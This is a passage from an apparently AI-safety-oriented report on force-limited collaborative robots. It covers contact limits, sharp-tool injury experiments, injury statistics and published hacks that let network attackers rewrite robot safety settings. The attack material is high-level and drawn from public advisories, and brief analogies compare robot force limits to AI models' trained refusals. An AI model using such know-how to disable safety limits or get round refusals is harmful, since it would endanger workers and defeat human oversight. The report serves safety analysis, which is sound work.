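Changing a blade's shape to make it safer would defeat its purpose. Cody Bressler, an engineer at Southwest Research Institute in Texas, writes in *Are cobots really safe and easy to use?* that a force-limited robot holding a sharp knife can still cut or stab a worker. Its force control isn't sensitive enough to prevent this, and if it were, the robot couldn't do its cutting work. Bressler concludes that the knife needs guarding, which removes most of the benefit of a force-limited arm.

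A centimetre of blade with an edge a hundredth of a millimetre wide has an area of 0.001 cm², so even the highest pressure limit for the hand allows a force of only about 0.6 N, roughly the weight of an egg. The limits are based on pain measured with a blunt probe and don't strictly apply to blades, but a robot that pressed this lightly would struggle to cut a tomato. ISO/TS 15066 doesn't set a force limit for such tools. As Kirschner and colleagues note, it covers only blunt contact and requires designers to avoid sharp contact in all cases.

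Bressler also describes a robot that works a deep fryer. Its arm is safe in a collision, but the basket can drip hot oil on somebody, and a force limit doesn't prevent burns. The robot may not need a barrier, because the programmer can make the arm pause above the fryer until the oil has drained, and then it can work near people. The force limit is still useful because it deals with the collision hazard, which simplifies the programmer's problem.

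ISO's *Robotics* (2018), a technical report on end-effectors also known as ISO/TR 20218-1, gives more general guidance. It says that a tool or workpiece can pose more or less severe hazards than the robot's motion, and recommends rounding edges, keeping the tool light, and adjusting the program to the tool's shape. For instance, a robot that drives screws can move more slowly and over a shorter distance while a screw points towards the hole, because a finger could be between the two.

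Many grippers have their own motors, so limiting how hard the arm pushes doesn't limit how hard the gripper squeezes. ISO's report calls for a separate limit on grip force where the gripper could exceed safe levels. It also suggests sensors that switch the gripper off when somebody touches it, and puts the emergency stops for the arm and gripper under common control so that pressing a button stops both.

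### The arm as an incomplete machine

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066. Part 1 covers the arm and its controller, which it calls an "incomplete machine". Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the complete robot application, including the tool and program. The limits for contact with people are in an annex to Part 2, so they apply to the complete application.

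ISO also stopped using the term "collaborative robot" because, in its view, collaboration relates to the application and not to the robot alone. Under the new standard, an application is collaborative if it includes a task in which the operator and the working robot share a protected space. A manufacturer can still sell an arm with a force-limiting function, but the function doesn't guarantee that whatever a customer builds with the arm is safe near people.

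The committee uses an example to show why a list of dangerous robots would not replace judging each application. A robot might handle a small but harmful object, such as a hot metal bolt, or a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. Ranking the two jobs by size and weight would wrongly rate handling the tissues as more dangerous.

The new standard divides the work between two parties. The robot's manufacturer follows Part 1, which covers matters such as the arm's strength, stopping distance and safety functions. The integrator, who combines the arm with a tool and a task, follows Part 2. The integrator chooses the end-effector, consults the people who will use the system, and assesses the risks of the whole application. According to ISO's report on end-effectors, this assessment starts from the assumption that no one has taken protective measures, so the integrator can't begin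 by assuming that the arm's force limit has already dealt with the risks.

Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the work on ISO/TS 15066 and now works for Universal Robots, describes a common misunderstanding about Part 2 in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). Many factories buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and may assume that Part 2 doesn't apply to them. It does, because its requirements cover integration, whoever does it. There is no equivalent of Part 2 for a company that connects a bought AI model to its own accounts.

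The manufacturer must tell the integrator which tests to repeat after a change of parts or added equipment that could affect the safety functions. The integrator must give the user a handbook for the complete installation. DGUV also wants new force and pressure measurements after a refit or a change of program. Kirschner and colleagues timed this work at about 0.87 hours for one contact point and one body part, and just over five hours for three contact points and two body parts. They consider that too expensive for factories that often change their robots' tasks, though these robots are largely meant for such changes. The requirement is sensible, but the time it takes gives busy factories a reason to skip the measurements.

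### Current legal status

ISO hasn't withdrawn the older specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which is still on sale but listed as due for revision. Work on its planned successor, ISO 15066-1, began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The new document will cover thresholds for physical contact with robots and with moving machine parts more generally.

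The 2025 standards gained legal weight in the European Union on 7 September 2026. The European Commission added both parts of ISO 10218 to the list of standards under the Machinery Directive, the EU law on machine safety, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). If a manufacturer follows a listed standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

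That list will last only a few months, because the Commission's decision repeals it on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive. Manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old law and the new one, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. They will then need a list under the Regulation to keep the presumption.

According to Nemko, a testing and certification company, the Regulation also places all the manufacturer's duties on anyone who changes a machine in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee and that affects the machine's compliance by adding a hazard or increasing a risk. These duties include a full safety assessment and a new CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. A factory that replaces a padded gripper with a blade could therefore become the legal manufacturer of the modified machine.

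The Machinery Regulation will also cover AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when it detects a hand. A law in force since July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for this kind of high-risk AI from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

### Robots too weak to need strong controls

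Most force-limited robots are physically able to exceed their force limits. Their control systems enforce the limits, and the integrator can usually adjust the settings. An attacker or a careless technician with access to those settings can raise the limits. DGUV therefore requires a design in which nobody can switch off or change the limits in a way that creates a danger.

DGUV also counts only limits that the manufacturer has built and identified as safety functions. If a robot moves slowly only because its work program limits its speed, the person measuring the forces must switch that restriction off or assume the worst case. Applied to AI, the rule would mean testing a model's dangerous abilities with its trained refusals removed.

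ISO 10218 now recognises a class of robots whose hardware is weak in itself. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the three conditions for Class I:

- The moving parts of the arm have a mass of 10 kg or less.
- The arm can't move its tool faster than 250 millimetres per second.
- The arm can't exert a force of more than 50 N.

A robot must meet all three at its maximum capability, without help from any safety function. Every other industrial robot belongs to Class II. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that he expects Class II to include the vast majority of industrial robots.

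Class I is an intrinsic cap in the strict sense, because raising a software limit can't make the arm stronger than its motors allow. ISO therefore sets lighter requirements for its control system. Engineers grade these systems by performance level, from a to e, based on how unlikely a dangerous failure is. Safety functions in a Class II robot normally have to reach level d. One accepted way to reach it is to keep dangerous failures below 4.43 in ten million hours of operation, or about one in 250 years of continuous running. Level b is enough for Class I, because the arm is still slow, light and weak if the control circuit fails. A single circuit with no monitoring can achieve level b.

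The thresholds are consistent with the pain data. Ferraro and colleagues explain that ISO assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 cm², over which 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm². Both figures are below the lowest limits in DGUV's table, 65 N and 110 N/cm² for the face. The cap also leaves some margin for a blunt tool. For a clamped hand, the ISO/TS 15066 formula predicts an impact of about 153 N from the heaviest and fastest arm in the class. Adding a 2 kg tool raises this to about 181 N, still far below 280 N.

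The assumption about area does not hold for a pointed tool. If a Class I arm pushes a screwdriver with a 0.1 cm² tip against a trapped hand, 50 N produces 500 N/cm², well above the highest clamped limit of 300 N/cm². The arm can now do harm even though its hardware still limits the force to 50 N, and it stays in Class I because none of the three conditions concerns the tool's shape.

The tool can also require better controls than the arm provides. Suppose a dangerous tool has a stop function at level c, and the application needs it to work as a single function with the arm's level b stop. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that the combination reaches level b at best, because it can't be more reliable than its weaker part. The integrator then has to improve the arm's controls or add a separate safety function outside the arm. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that ISO could identify some complete,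 low-risk applications as safe by design, which would probably require conditions beyond the arm's mass, speed and force.

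## Laboratory measurements of force-limited robots and their tools

The speed limits that engineers derive from ISO/TS 15066 are only as accurate as the formula behind them. Kirschner and colleagues tested that formula in 2022 on four commercial robot arms. Each arm drove its bare flange, the plate where a tool would attach, into a force gauge that stood in for a trapped hand. The researchers set the speeds with the formula, treating the hand as unable to recoil, so every collision should have peaked at the hand's limit of 280 N. They tested each arm at two points, one near the centre of its working area and one farther out.

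| Arm | Speed (m/s) | Peak force near the centre (N) | Peak force farther out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Five of the eight forces were above the limit. According to DGUV's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021), gauges from different makers typically disagree by 5 to 10 percent, which is 14 to 28 N at this limit. That disagreement could explain why the 289 and 292 N readings were above the limit, but not the 368 or 427 N readings.

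At the same speed, every arm hit harder near the centre than farther out. The formula can't predict this because it uses half the mass of the arm's moving parts, whatever the arm's pose. The pose changes how much of that mass a person feels, and the force also depends on how soon the arm detects the contact and how far it travels before stopping. For the Franka arm, Kirschner and colleagues also calculated the effective mass from the pose. This method allowed a higher speed, 0.55 m/s, at which the arm hit with 413 and 347 N.

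The formula allows about 1.25 m/s if the programmer treats a briefly trapped hand as free. Kirschner and colleagues list a force of more than 500 N for the Franka arm at around this speed, but they seem not to have measured it. They write that they skipped these tests on the hand because they expected forces above their gauge's 500 N limit. That expectation is reasonable because the formula makes force proportional to speed, so 289 N at 0.40 m/s would become about 930 N at the 1.29 m/s it allows for this arm.

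They also report that the formula usually overestimates the force on a person's back, but the speeds they list for those tests don't match the formula, so this result is hard to interpret. One of the four authors held shares in Franka Emika, whose arm produced the lowest forces at both points in the hand test.

### The cost of measuring again

An integrator can avoid the formula by measuring the forces directly, but this is slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed about half an hour to prepare each contact point, then around six trials to find the fastest speed that met the limit. Their total for a small set of contacts was about 5.2 hours, excluding pressure measurements and any changes to the robot's path. At that rate, a factory that changed its setup every week would spend about 270 hours a year on force measurements. The researchers estimate that even a minor adjustment to the workplace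 can stop production for up to a working day.

As a remedy, they propose mapping the forces that each arm produces at different speeds and positions. An integrator could then look up a promising starting speed and would need fewer trials to confirm it. The map would still need correcting for a heavy tool, and it would not show whether a tool was sharp.

### How well the pain limits hold up

The force limits are also uncertain. Many came from a search of older literature, and Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) describe them as preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. The researchers tested 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body. For clamping, a hand-cranked press pushed a probe slowly into the skin until the volunteer felt slight pain and pressed a switch. For collisions, the researchers swung a weight at the volunteer a little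 faster each time until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't see or hear the blow coming and tense their muscles.

The table compares the standard's force limits with those that Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt contact. Each proposed limit is the force at which about three-quarters of people have begun to feel pain.

| Place on the body | Clamped, ISO (N) | Clamped, Behrens (N) | Brief impact, ISO (N) | Brief impact, Behrens (N) |
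|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 130 | 150 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 440 | 200 |

The limits for the hand are well supported, but those for a blow to the abdomen or thigh are more than twice the proposed values. On average, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in blunt clamping. The standard allows twice as much, which is slightly generous, though DGUV had considered it cautious.

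A force can exceed a pain limit without injuring anyone. None of the volunteers had even slight skin damage, and Behrens and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bruising or swelling began at roughly three times the force that first caused pain. On that basis, the 427 N from the Techman arm would probably hurt a trapped hand without injuring it, provided the contact was blunt.

The pressure limits are less well supported. Behrens and colleagues repeated part of the Mainz experiment on which they are based, using the same square-ended probe and a control group of 11. For the abdomen, they put the pressure at which 90 percent of people felt pain at 49 N/cm², while the Mainz team had reported 335 N/cm². Across the body, the Mainz values were nearly three times as high on average. Behrens and colleagues point out that a pressure of 335 N/cm² on the abdomen would take a force of about 335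 N, whereas the Mainz team reported pain there at 36 N.

The control group had only 11 people, and both teams had to estimate the pressure at the probe's rounded corners, where their sensor film didn't reach. However, a larger study supports the lower values. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men, whose results differed from those of the men in the control group by only about 20 percent on average.

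Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted the older contact limits unchanged. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the results of the newer pain research have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

Even among blunt objects, shape makes a large difference to the force at which contact hurts. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a weight of about 13 kg at the upper arms and thighs of 37 young men. When the weight was fitted with a cylinder of 40 mm radius, the pain limit for the upper arm was 272 N. With a wedge whose edge was rounded to 5 mm, it fell to 168 N, below the standard's limit of 300 N. The pain limit for the thigh fell from 311 to 255 N. Han and colleagues doubt that one force limit per body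 part can cover robots of every shape. Their volunteers were all men aged 19 to 32, so the exact figures may not suit a mixed workforce, but the comparison between shapes used the same men.

Regulators have questioned the limits since before ISO published them. *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, a 2012 review funded by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined the evidence for the force limits in a draft of ISO/TS 15066 and the methods for testing them. It also considered how people behave around robots, how often equipment fails, and whether protective clothing would help in a collision. Practical advice is still in preparation. In June 2026, HSE and the Regulatory Innovation Office announced a project to write the UK's first joint industry guidance on collaborative robots, according to HSE Network's *HSE Launches New Collaborative Robotics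 Safety Guidance* (2026).

### What edged and pointed tools do

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) studied when skin breaks using pig claws and chicken legs from slaughtered animals, because researchers can't cut volunteers. They dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto the tissue at 0.2 to 2.0 m/s, in 351 impacts on pig and 117 on chicken. The weights had aluminium tips shaped as a wedge, a pointed corner or the edge of a thin sheet.

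The pointed corner cut chicken skin at 78 N on average, with a standard deviation of 18 N. This average is below the 140 N limit for sustained clamping and far below the 280 N limit for a brief blow to the hand. The same corner cut pig skin at 496 N on average, but the standard deviation was 391 N, so some of those cuts probably also happened below 280 N. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), by another robotics team, interprets these experiments as showing that ISO's limits, which are meant for blunt contact, are too high to prevent skin damage from clamping by sharp objects.

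Kirschner and colleagues then tested whether a limit chosen for a particular tool would work. They fitted a real robot arm with a Phillips screwdriver and later with a breadboard, a thin board for electronic circuits. They put the arm in a pose that kept its effective mass low, at 1.5 kg with the screwdriver and 1.9 kg with the board. They used the drop tests to choose a speed at which a tip of similar shape and mass should leave only an imprint, which was 0.1 m/s for the screwdriver and 0.2 m/s for the board. They then drove each tool into pig claws tied against a wooden wall.

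The screwdriver struck bone 16 times and left eight imprints. The board struck 13 times and left 13 imprints. Neither tool cut the skin or damaged muscle or bone. For the same 1.5 kg, the standard's formula for a blunt blow to a clamped hand allows about 0.8 m/s, eight times the speed Kirschner and colleagues chose for the screwdriver.

A general limit thus failed with a pointed tip, but a limit recalculated for that tool worked. Recalculating the limit required knowing the tool's shape, the arm's pose and where a hand could get trapped, so only someone who knew the finished application could do it. This suggests that a cap can still work after a change of tools if someone sets it again for each one.

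The evidence for the recalculated limit is still thin. A run of 16 contacts without a cut would occur about one time in twenty even if one contact in six broke the skin. In the drop tests, Kirschner and colleagues repeated each condition only three times and declined to draw statistical conclusions. They also tested the screwdriver only on pig tissue, the less demanding test.

### How far animal tissue stands in for people

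Skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick. Chicken skin is thinner, at 0.6 to 1.5 mm, while pig skin ranges from 1 to 6 mm, and heat treatment in slaughterhouses toughens it. The average force needed for the pointed corner to cut human skin may therefore lie between the chicken figure of 78 N and the pig figure of 496 N. That range is too wide for setting a limit, so a cautious engineer would use the chicken figure.

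Pig bones are the better model for human bones, because chicken bones are hollow and break easily. The thin sheet broke pig bones at about 1,000 to 1,800 N. Kirschner and colleagues cite an experiment in which the fingers of human cadavers were clamped in car windows. Most fractures there occurred at a similar force, 1,011 to 2,129 N, although one finger broke at only 291 N. Tests on dead tissue can't measure pain or reliably show bruising. Kirschner and colleagues think only tests on human tissue can settle how good the substitutes are.

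The animal results are more reliable for comparing shapes and situations than for setting an exact value. Han and colleagues found that a narrower contact surface also lowers the tolerable force in living people, at forces too low to cut, so the direction of the effect is not specific to pig skin.

### Free and glancing contact

A hand is harder to injure when it is free to move away. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) hung a pig's foot on a pendulum weighted to behave like a human forearm or whole arm, and struck it with a second pendulum representing the robot. In 720 impacts with the same three shapes, causing an injury took more than twice the robot mass and speed needed in the clamped tests.

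Slowing the robot also helped, but less for the pointed corner than for the other shapes. With the heavier of the two arms, the pointed corner cut the skin in 63 percent of impacts at speeds up to 2 m/s, 32 percent of those below 1 m/s and 17 percent of those below 0.5 m/s. The wedge and the sheet made no cuts below 0.5 m/s. Arranging the workplace so that nobody's hand can get trapped makes it a good deal safer, but the integrator still has to account for a pointed tool.

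Those impacts were all head-on, whereas many accidental contacts are glancing. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, made 1,080 glancing impacts at 1 to 2 m/s, of which 107, or about 10 percent, cut the skin. The head-on tests had produced cuts in 46 percent of impacts, even though they included slower ones. Of the 107 glancing cuts, 27 occurred at 45 degrees and 80 at the steeper angle of 70 degrees. Glancing impacts also caused 50 abrasions, whereas the head-on tests had caused none. Head-on tests therefore seem a cautious basis for a limit on cuts.

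Kirschner and colleagues also propose replacing force limits with energy limits. A controller can calculate the arm's kinetic energy from its effective mass and speed before any contact, whereas it can measure the force only once the arm has hit something. For each tool shape and type of injury, they set the threshold at the energy below which only 5 percent of the recorded injuries occurred. Staying below the threshold therefore makes an injury less likely but doesn't rule it out. Someone must still update the controller's settings after a tool change, because the threshold depends on the tool's shape.

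### A robot that has to cut

A force limit can't make a knife safe, so Wright, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm*, looked for other safety measures. They attached a kitchen knife to a UR10 arm, which sliced four pork loins into 33 chops, trimmed the fat and cut the meat into 158 cubes.

Their main safeguard is a virtual box around the cutting board. The software checks the planned path and moves any point outside the box back to its boundary. While the arm is moving, it checks each step again and blocks any that would leave the box. The limit applies to the gripper's position, so whoever sets it has to allow for the length of the blade. The box protects a worker standing beside the table, but not one who reaches in to place more meat.

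For that case, Wright and colleagues tried to make the knife detect what it touches by fitting it with a distance sensor and a motion sensor. They trained a program to judge from the readings whether the blade was touching meat. In these tests a person, not the robot, held the knife. The program was wrong in 1.9 to 9.6 percent of readings, depending on the task and on whether it had already seen data from the same piece of meat. Most of the results missed the target of under 3 percent, and Wright and colleagues say a finished safety system would need an error rate of zero.

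The researchers were more hopeful about detecting an object up to a tenth of a second before contact, and they report error rates below 1 percent for this. Their counts give about 0.7 percent for all tasks together (the 0.007 percent in their results appears to be a fraction with a percent sign added). But almost all readings come from moments when nothing is about to touch the blade, so a program that never gave a warning would also have a low error rate. The researchers recorded 76 cutting tasks at 100 readings a second and used 40 percent of the data for testing. If each recording contained one approach, only about 300 test readings would come from an approach. The program missed 305, so it may have missed nearly all of them.

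A better detector would still have to distinguish a hand from a pork loin, because the knife is supposed to touch the meat. Wright and colleagues leave that problem to future work and present the system only as a proof of concept. For now, the box is the more convincing safeguard, and a worker's hands have to stay out of it while the knife is moving.

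## Injuries and security failures recorded with robots in use

Laboratory tests can establish how hard a force-limited arm hits and what its tool does to skin, but only accident records can show how often such arms hurt people at work. The people who write those records seldom note whether the robot had a force limit. Even the word "cobot" in a record wouldn't show that it had one. Haghighi and colleagues explain that the term also covers robots that a person guides by hand and robots that keep their distance from people.

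Death records also don't identify the robot model. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching a federal database of fatal accidents, which omits brand names. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. Twenty-four of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

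### Injuries in Ohio and across the United States

The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio's state insurer for workplace accidents. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched its files for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "effector". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matching claims, and the team kept 1,076. In 85 percent of these, the insurer paid only for medical care, which means the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Open wounds were the most common diagnosis, followed closely by bruises. Each appeared in roughly three in ten claims, and some workers had both.

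The open wounds fit the laboratory finding that points and edges can cut skin at forces within ISO's limits. But the claims describe each accident in only one to three sentences, and Suresh and colleagues don't break the wounds down by cause. A sharp workpiece or the corner of a fixture could have caused the cuts as easily as a tool.

Suresh and colleagues class 815 claims, or 75.7 percent, as "collaborative", a label that describes how people worked with the robot. The figure therefore does not measure the share of injuries caused by force-limited robots. Reviewers applied the label to tasks such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and the alternative was a machine working by itself, like a driverless vehicle. A welder hurt while loading a conventional welding robot could therefore count as collaborative, and welders filed more of the claims than any other occupation.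 The claims also go back to 2001, fifteen years before ISO published its force limits.

A force limit could have helped with only some of these injuries. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts into place, and another tenth from slips and falls. In 202 claims, the robot had no power. Contact with objects or equipment accounts for 58 percent, but that includes 165 people who bumped into something themselves.

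The number of claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades, and the number involving at least eight days off work fell by 61 percent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped, including the 2012 and 2016 standards for collaborative applications. Those two came too late to explain more than the last part of the fall. The researchers lacked reliable employee counts and couldn't calculate injury rates, so claims may have fallen simply because fewer people were working near robots.

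US employers must report to OSHA, the national workplace safety agency, any accident that leads to an amputation, a hospital stay or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents among these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the usual injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. From the employers' accounts, the researchers concluded that robots need guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

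The study contains little information about tools. Sanders and colleagues ask for more detailed narratives. Suresh and colleagues point out that earlier injury studies, including this one, didn't examine robot types or specific hazards in detail, and they recommend recording the robot's model number. But cutting off a finger takes either far more force than ISO allows or a shearing edge, so the amputations probably involved stronger robots or a kind of harm that a force limit doesn't prevent.

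### German accident rates

Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety*, by David Brandt, a technology officer at the company, estimates the accident rate per robot in Germany. Brandt got the accident counts from Matthias Umbreit, the ISO committee member, who worked for Germany's accident insurers until he retired. In 2018, industrial robots were involved in 169 of the 35,732 accidents with stationary machinery that led to at least three days off work. Brandt divided the yearly counts by the International Federation of Robotics' estimates of robots in use. For 2020, this gave about one such accident for every 2,300 robots (0.043 percent). He calculated that the rate had been falling by 6 to 7 percent a year.

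Universal Robots sells force-limited arms and benefits from reassuring numbers, though the counts come from the insurers. More importantly, the counts cover every kind of industrial robot, and most of these are conventional machines. A rate per robot also falls whenever a factory adds robots to a fenced area that people rarely enter, even if the work outside the fence is no safer. Brandt compares the rate with an American estimate of 8 percent a year for forklifts, which would make a forklift 186 times as dangerous. The comparison is biased against forklifts because every forklift has a driver, and the two countries may not count the same injuries.

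### Known accidents with force-limited robots

Very few cobot accidents have been described in published sources. *Collaborative robots: real sources of danger?* (2020), an article from the German trade publisher Leuze, counts 771 accidents with industrial robots over four years, three of them fatal. Only three of the 771 are known to have involved cobots. All three happened while people were setting up the robot and caused serious but non-fatal injuries.

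The article names no source for these three cases, and no primary report of them appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the arm, the tool or the workpiece did the harm, or even whether the robots were force-limited. The only detail given is that the accidents happened during set-up, which suggests that the safety limits may have been off. In *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, a talk at a German safety conference, Umbreit (2019) mentions that a robot's safety limits can be inactive during programming. An enabling switch, which a technician must hold for the arm to move, is then meant to protect people. If the limits were off in these cases, the accidents would show why Saltzer and Schroeder insisted that a check must also cover start-up and maintenance, but they would not be evidence against the limits themselves.

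Among industrial robots in general, a smaller share of accidents happens during set-up. Of the 52 severe accidents from 2009 to 2016 that Umbreit breaks down, only 13 percent happened during trial running, assembly, set-up and other work, and 77 percent during production or faults. A later talk, Umbreit (2021), in *Industrierobotik*, reports that more than three-quarters of all accidents with industrial robots happened while somebody was clearing a fault. All three cobot accidents happened during set-up, which is a striking contrast, but three cases from an unnamed source are weak evidence of a difference.

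In a better-known accident, a chess-playing robot that was not force-limited broke a seven-year-old's finger at a Moscow tournament in 2022. Universal Robots responded that the arm was not one of its own, that the gripper had hard edges, and that a force-limited arm would have stopped after touching the child. The last claim is plausible, but the company has an interest in making it because it sells such arms, and an arm can still hurt a trapped finger before it stops. The company mostly proposed changes to the application, such as a softer gripper and sensors that allow the arm to move only when nobody is near.

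Inspectors' findings give a better idea of where the danger lies than the accident reports do. Umbreit lists the faults that commonly turn up in collaborative applications:

- edges that can shear a finger
- grippers that have sharp edges or keep moving after the stop signal
- speeds that are too high where a hand could get trapped

The gripper and often the shear edges are added to the arm, and the integrator chooses the speed. *Working safely with collaborative robots* (Amin, Cockburn and colleagues, 2022), an Australian review that included interviews with people in the industry, found that companies were also inconsistent in how they tested a robot after giving it a new task or end-effector. Neither source shows that these faults caused injuries, but they match what one would expect from the laboratory tests.

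### Why there are so few recorded injuries

The three recorded accidents with cobots are fewer than a rough calculation would predict. Amin and colleagues put cobots at about 3 percent of robot sales. If cobots had also made up 3 percent of the robots in German factories and had been as dangerous as the others, about 23 of the 771 accidents would have involved one. Their share of the robots in use was probably smaller, because they were newer than most robots, but even at 1 percent the expected number would be about eight. The comparison assumes that whoever recorded an accident also recorded whether the robot was a cobot.

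Effective force limits would explain a low number of recorded injuries. So would low speed, though robots largely meet the limits by moving slowly. *Cobotplaner* (Umbreit and Karacic, 2021) presents an online planning tool that calculates a permissible speed from the arm, the load and the contact. In its example, a robot lowering a flat part onto a stack, where it could trap a hand, may move at no more than 62 millimetres per second. Lowering the part by 30 centimetres then takes about five seconds. This gives a factory under time pressure a reason to run the robot faster, and Umbreit mentions trouble with cycle times alongside his complaint about excessive speed.

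Keeping people and robots apart may matter more. *Cobots* (Schmitt, 2024), a talk for the German insurer that covers the food industry, reports that people and cobots in the insurer's member companies mostly have separate work areas and tasks. The Leuze article describes workers who reach for the parts only after the arm has finished and stopped. A survey cited by EU-OSHA found that 10 percent of people in European industry had cobots at their workplace in 2024, so the robots are no longer rare. Contact with a moving arm may still be rare, however, and an arm that hardly ever touches anyone will have a good accident record whether or not its force limit works.

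Under-reporting lowers the counts further. The Ohio insurer doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and some workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation. The German threshold of three days off work makes it harder to judge force limits, because a bump that exceeds ISO's pain-based limits rarely keeps anyone at home that long. An arm could hit people with twice the permitted force every week without adding to the German statistics.

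The low counts are thus some evidence that force-limited robots rarely maim people, but hardly any evidence that the robots stay within their limits. Judging the two claims separately would require records of the robot's model, the tool, the measured force and the hours people spent within reach.

### Changing the limits from outside

A limit can also fail because somebody changes it. In 2017 the security company IOActive showed that an attacker on the same network could do this to three widely used arms from Universal Robots. By combining six flaws, the attacker could rewrite the safety settings and disable the emergency buttons and the virtual walls that confine the arm. IOActive developed the attack on the maker's simulator, which ran the robot's real control program, and published a video of an arm swinging wildly.

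The motors were as strong before the attack as after it, and only a number in a file had kept the force down. IOActive cites a Canadian study according to which even the middle-sized model could fracture a skull at low speed. When a limit is stored as a setting, anyone who can change the setting can remove the limit, and here that included anyone who could get onto the factory's network. A robot in ISO's Class I would be less exposed because its hardware is weak.

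Universal Robots had already included unauthorised changes to the safety settings and sharp tools that penetrate the skin in its list of dangers for integrators, which IOActive reproduces. The company left both dangers to the integrator, who was supposed to choose the limits and protect them with a password, but IOActive's attack didn't need the password.

IOActive had told the makers about its findings in January 2017. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, Rethink Robotics fixed its flaws in February, but Universal Robots had not fixed its own when IOActive published the details that summer. A Universal Robots spokesman told Fortune (2017) that the company knew about the report, worked constantly on "industrial hardening" and put its products through rigorous safety certification. A longer statement in Drives & Controls' *Hackers ‘could turn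 collaborative robots into killers’* discussed the benefits of technology and the risk of misuse but did not address the flaws.

Certification offers weak protection against this problem because performance levels cover failures from parts that wear out or break, not deliberate changes to the limit. If an attacker raises the limit, two circuits that check each other can both work perfectly and enforce the higher limit. A software flaw also affects every arm that runs the same version, while breakdowns tend to affect one arm at a time. IOActive mentions a Chinese factory with 64 of these arms.

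Researchers continued to find flaws. *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, a 2018 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described built-in passwords and missing login checks in a later version of the software, and rated the problem 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Alias Robotics, which sells security services for robots and so gains from such findings, complained that Universal Robots had ignored serious flaws that Alias reported in 2019. WaterISAC's *CISA ICS Alert* (2020) passed on a warning that, on robots from many makers, the programs that receive movement commands could let an attacker on a neighbouring network run code on the controller.

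In the latest case, from May 2026, CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) warned that attackers could get past the login on Universal Robots' current arms. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* reports that this flaw was also rated 9.8 and that the company released a fix. The company stressed that an attacker needs access to a network service that the owner must first switch on, and that firewalls normally block direct access from the internet. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, warned that factory networks often have few internal barriers, so an intruder who gets in anywhere might take over a whole fleet. Taking over a controller doesn't necessarily mean changing its force limits, because separate safety circuits may still enforce them, so IOActive's demonstration remains more worrying in that respect.

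In 2017, IOActive's researchers told Firstpost that they had seen no sign of real attacks using the flaws they had found. Injury statistics would be unlikely to reveal such an attack, because a robot arm with altered settings would look like any other malfunction to the person reporting the injury.

Safety rules have since been extended to cybersecurity. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects a robot's safety. The EU's incoming Machinery Regulation requires makers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard, and that control systems can withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create one. The Regulation covers only machines that reach the market once it applies. For arms already in factories, the force limit depends on owners installing updates and keeping outsiders off the network.

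## Experiments that give tools and information to limited AI models

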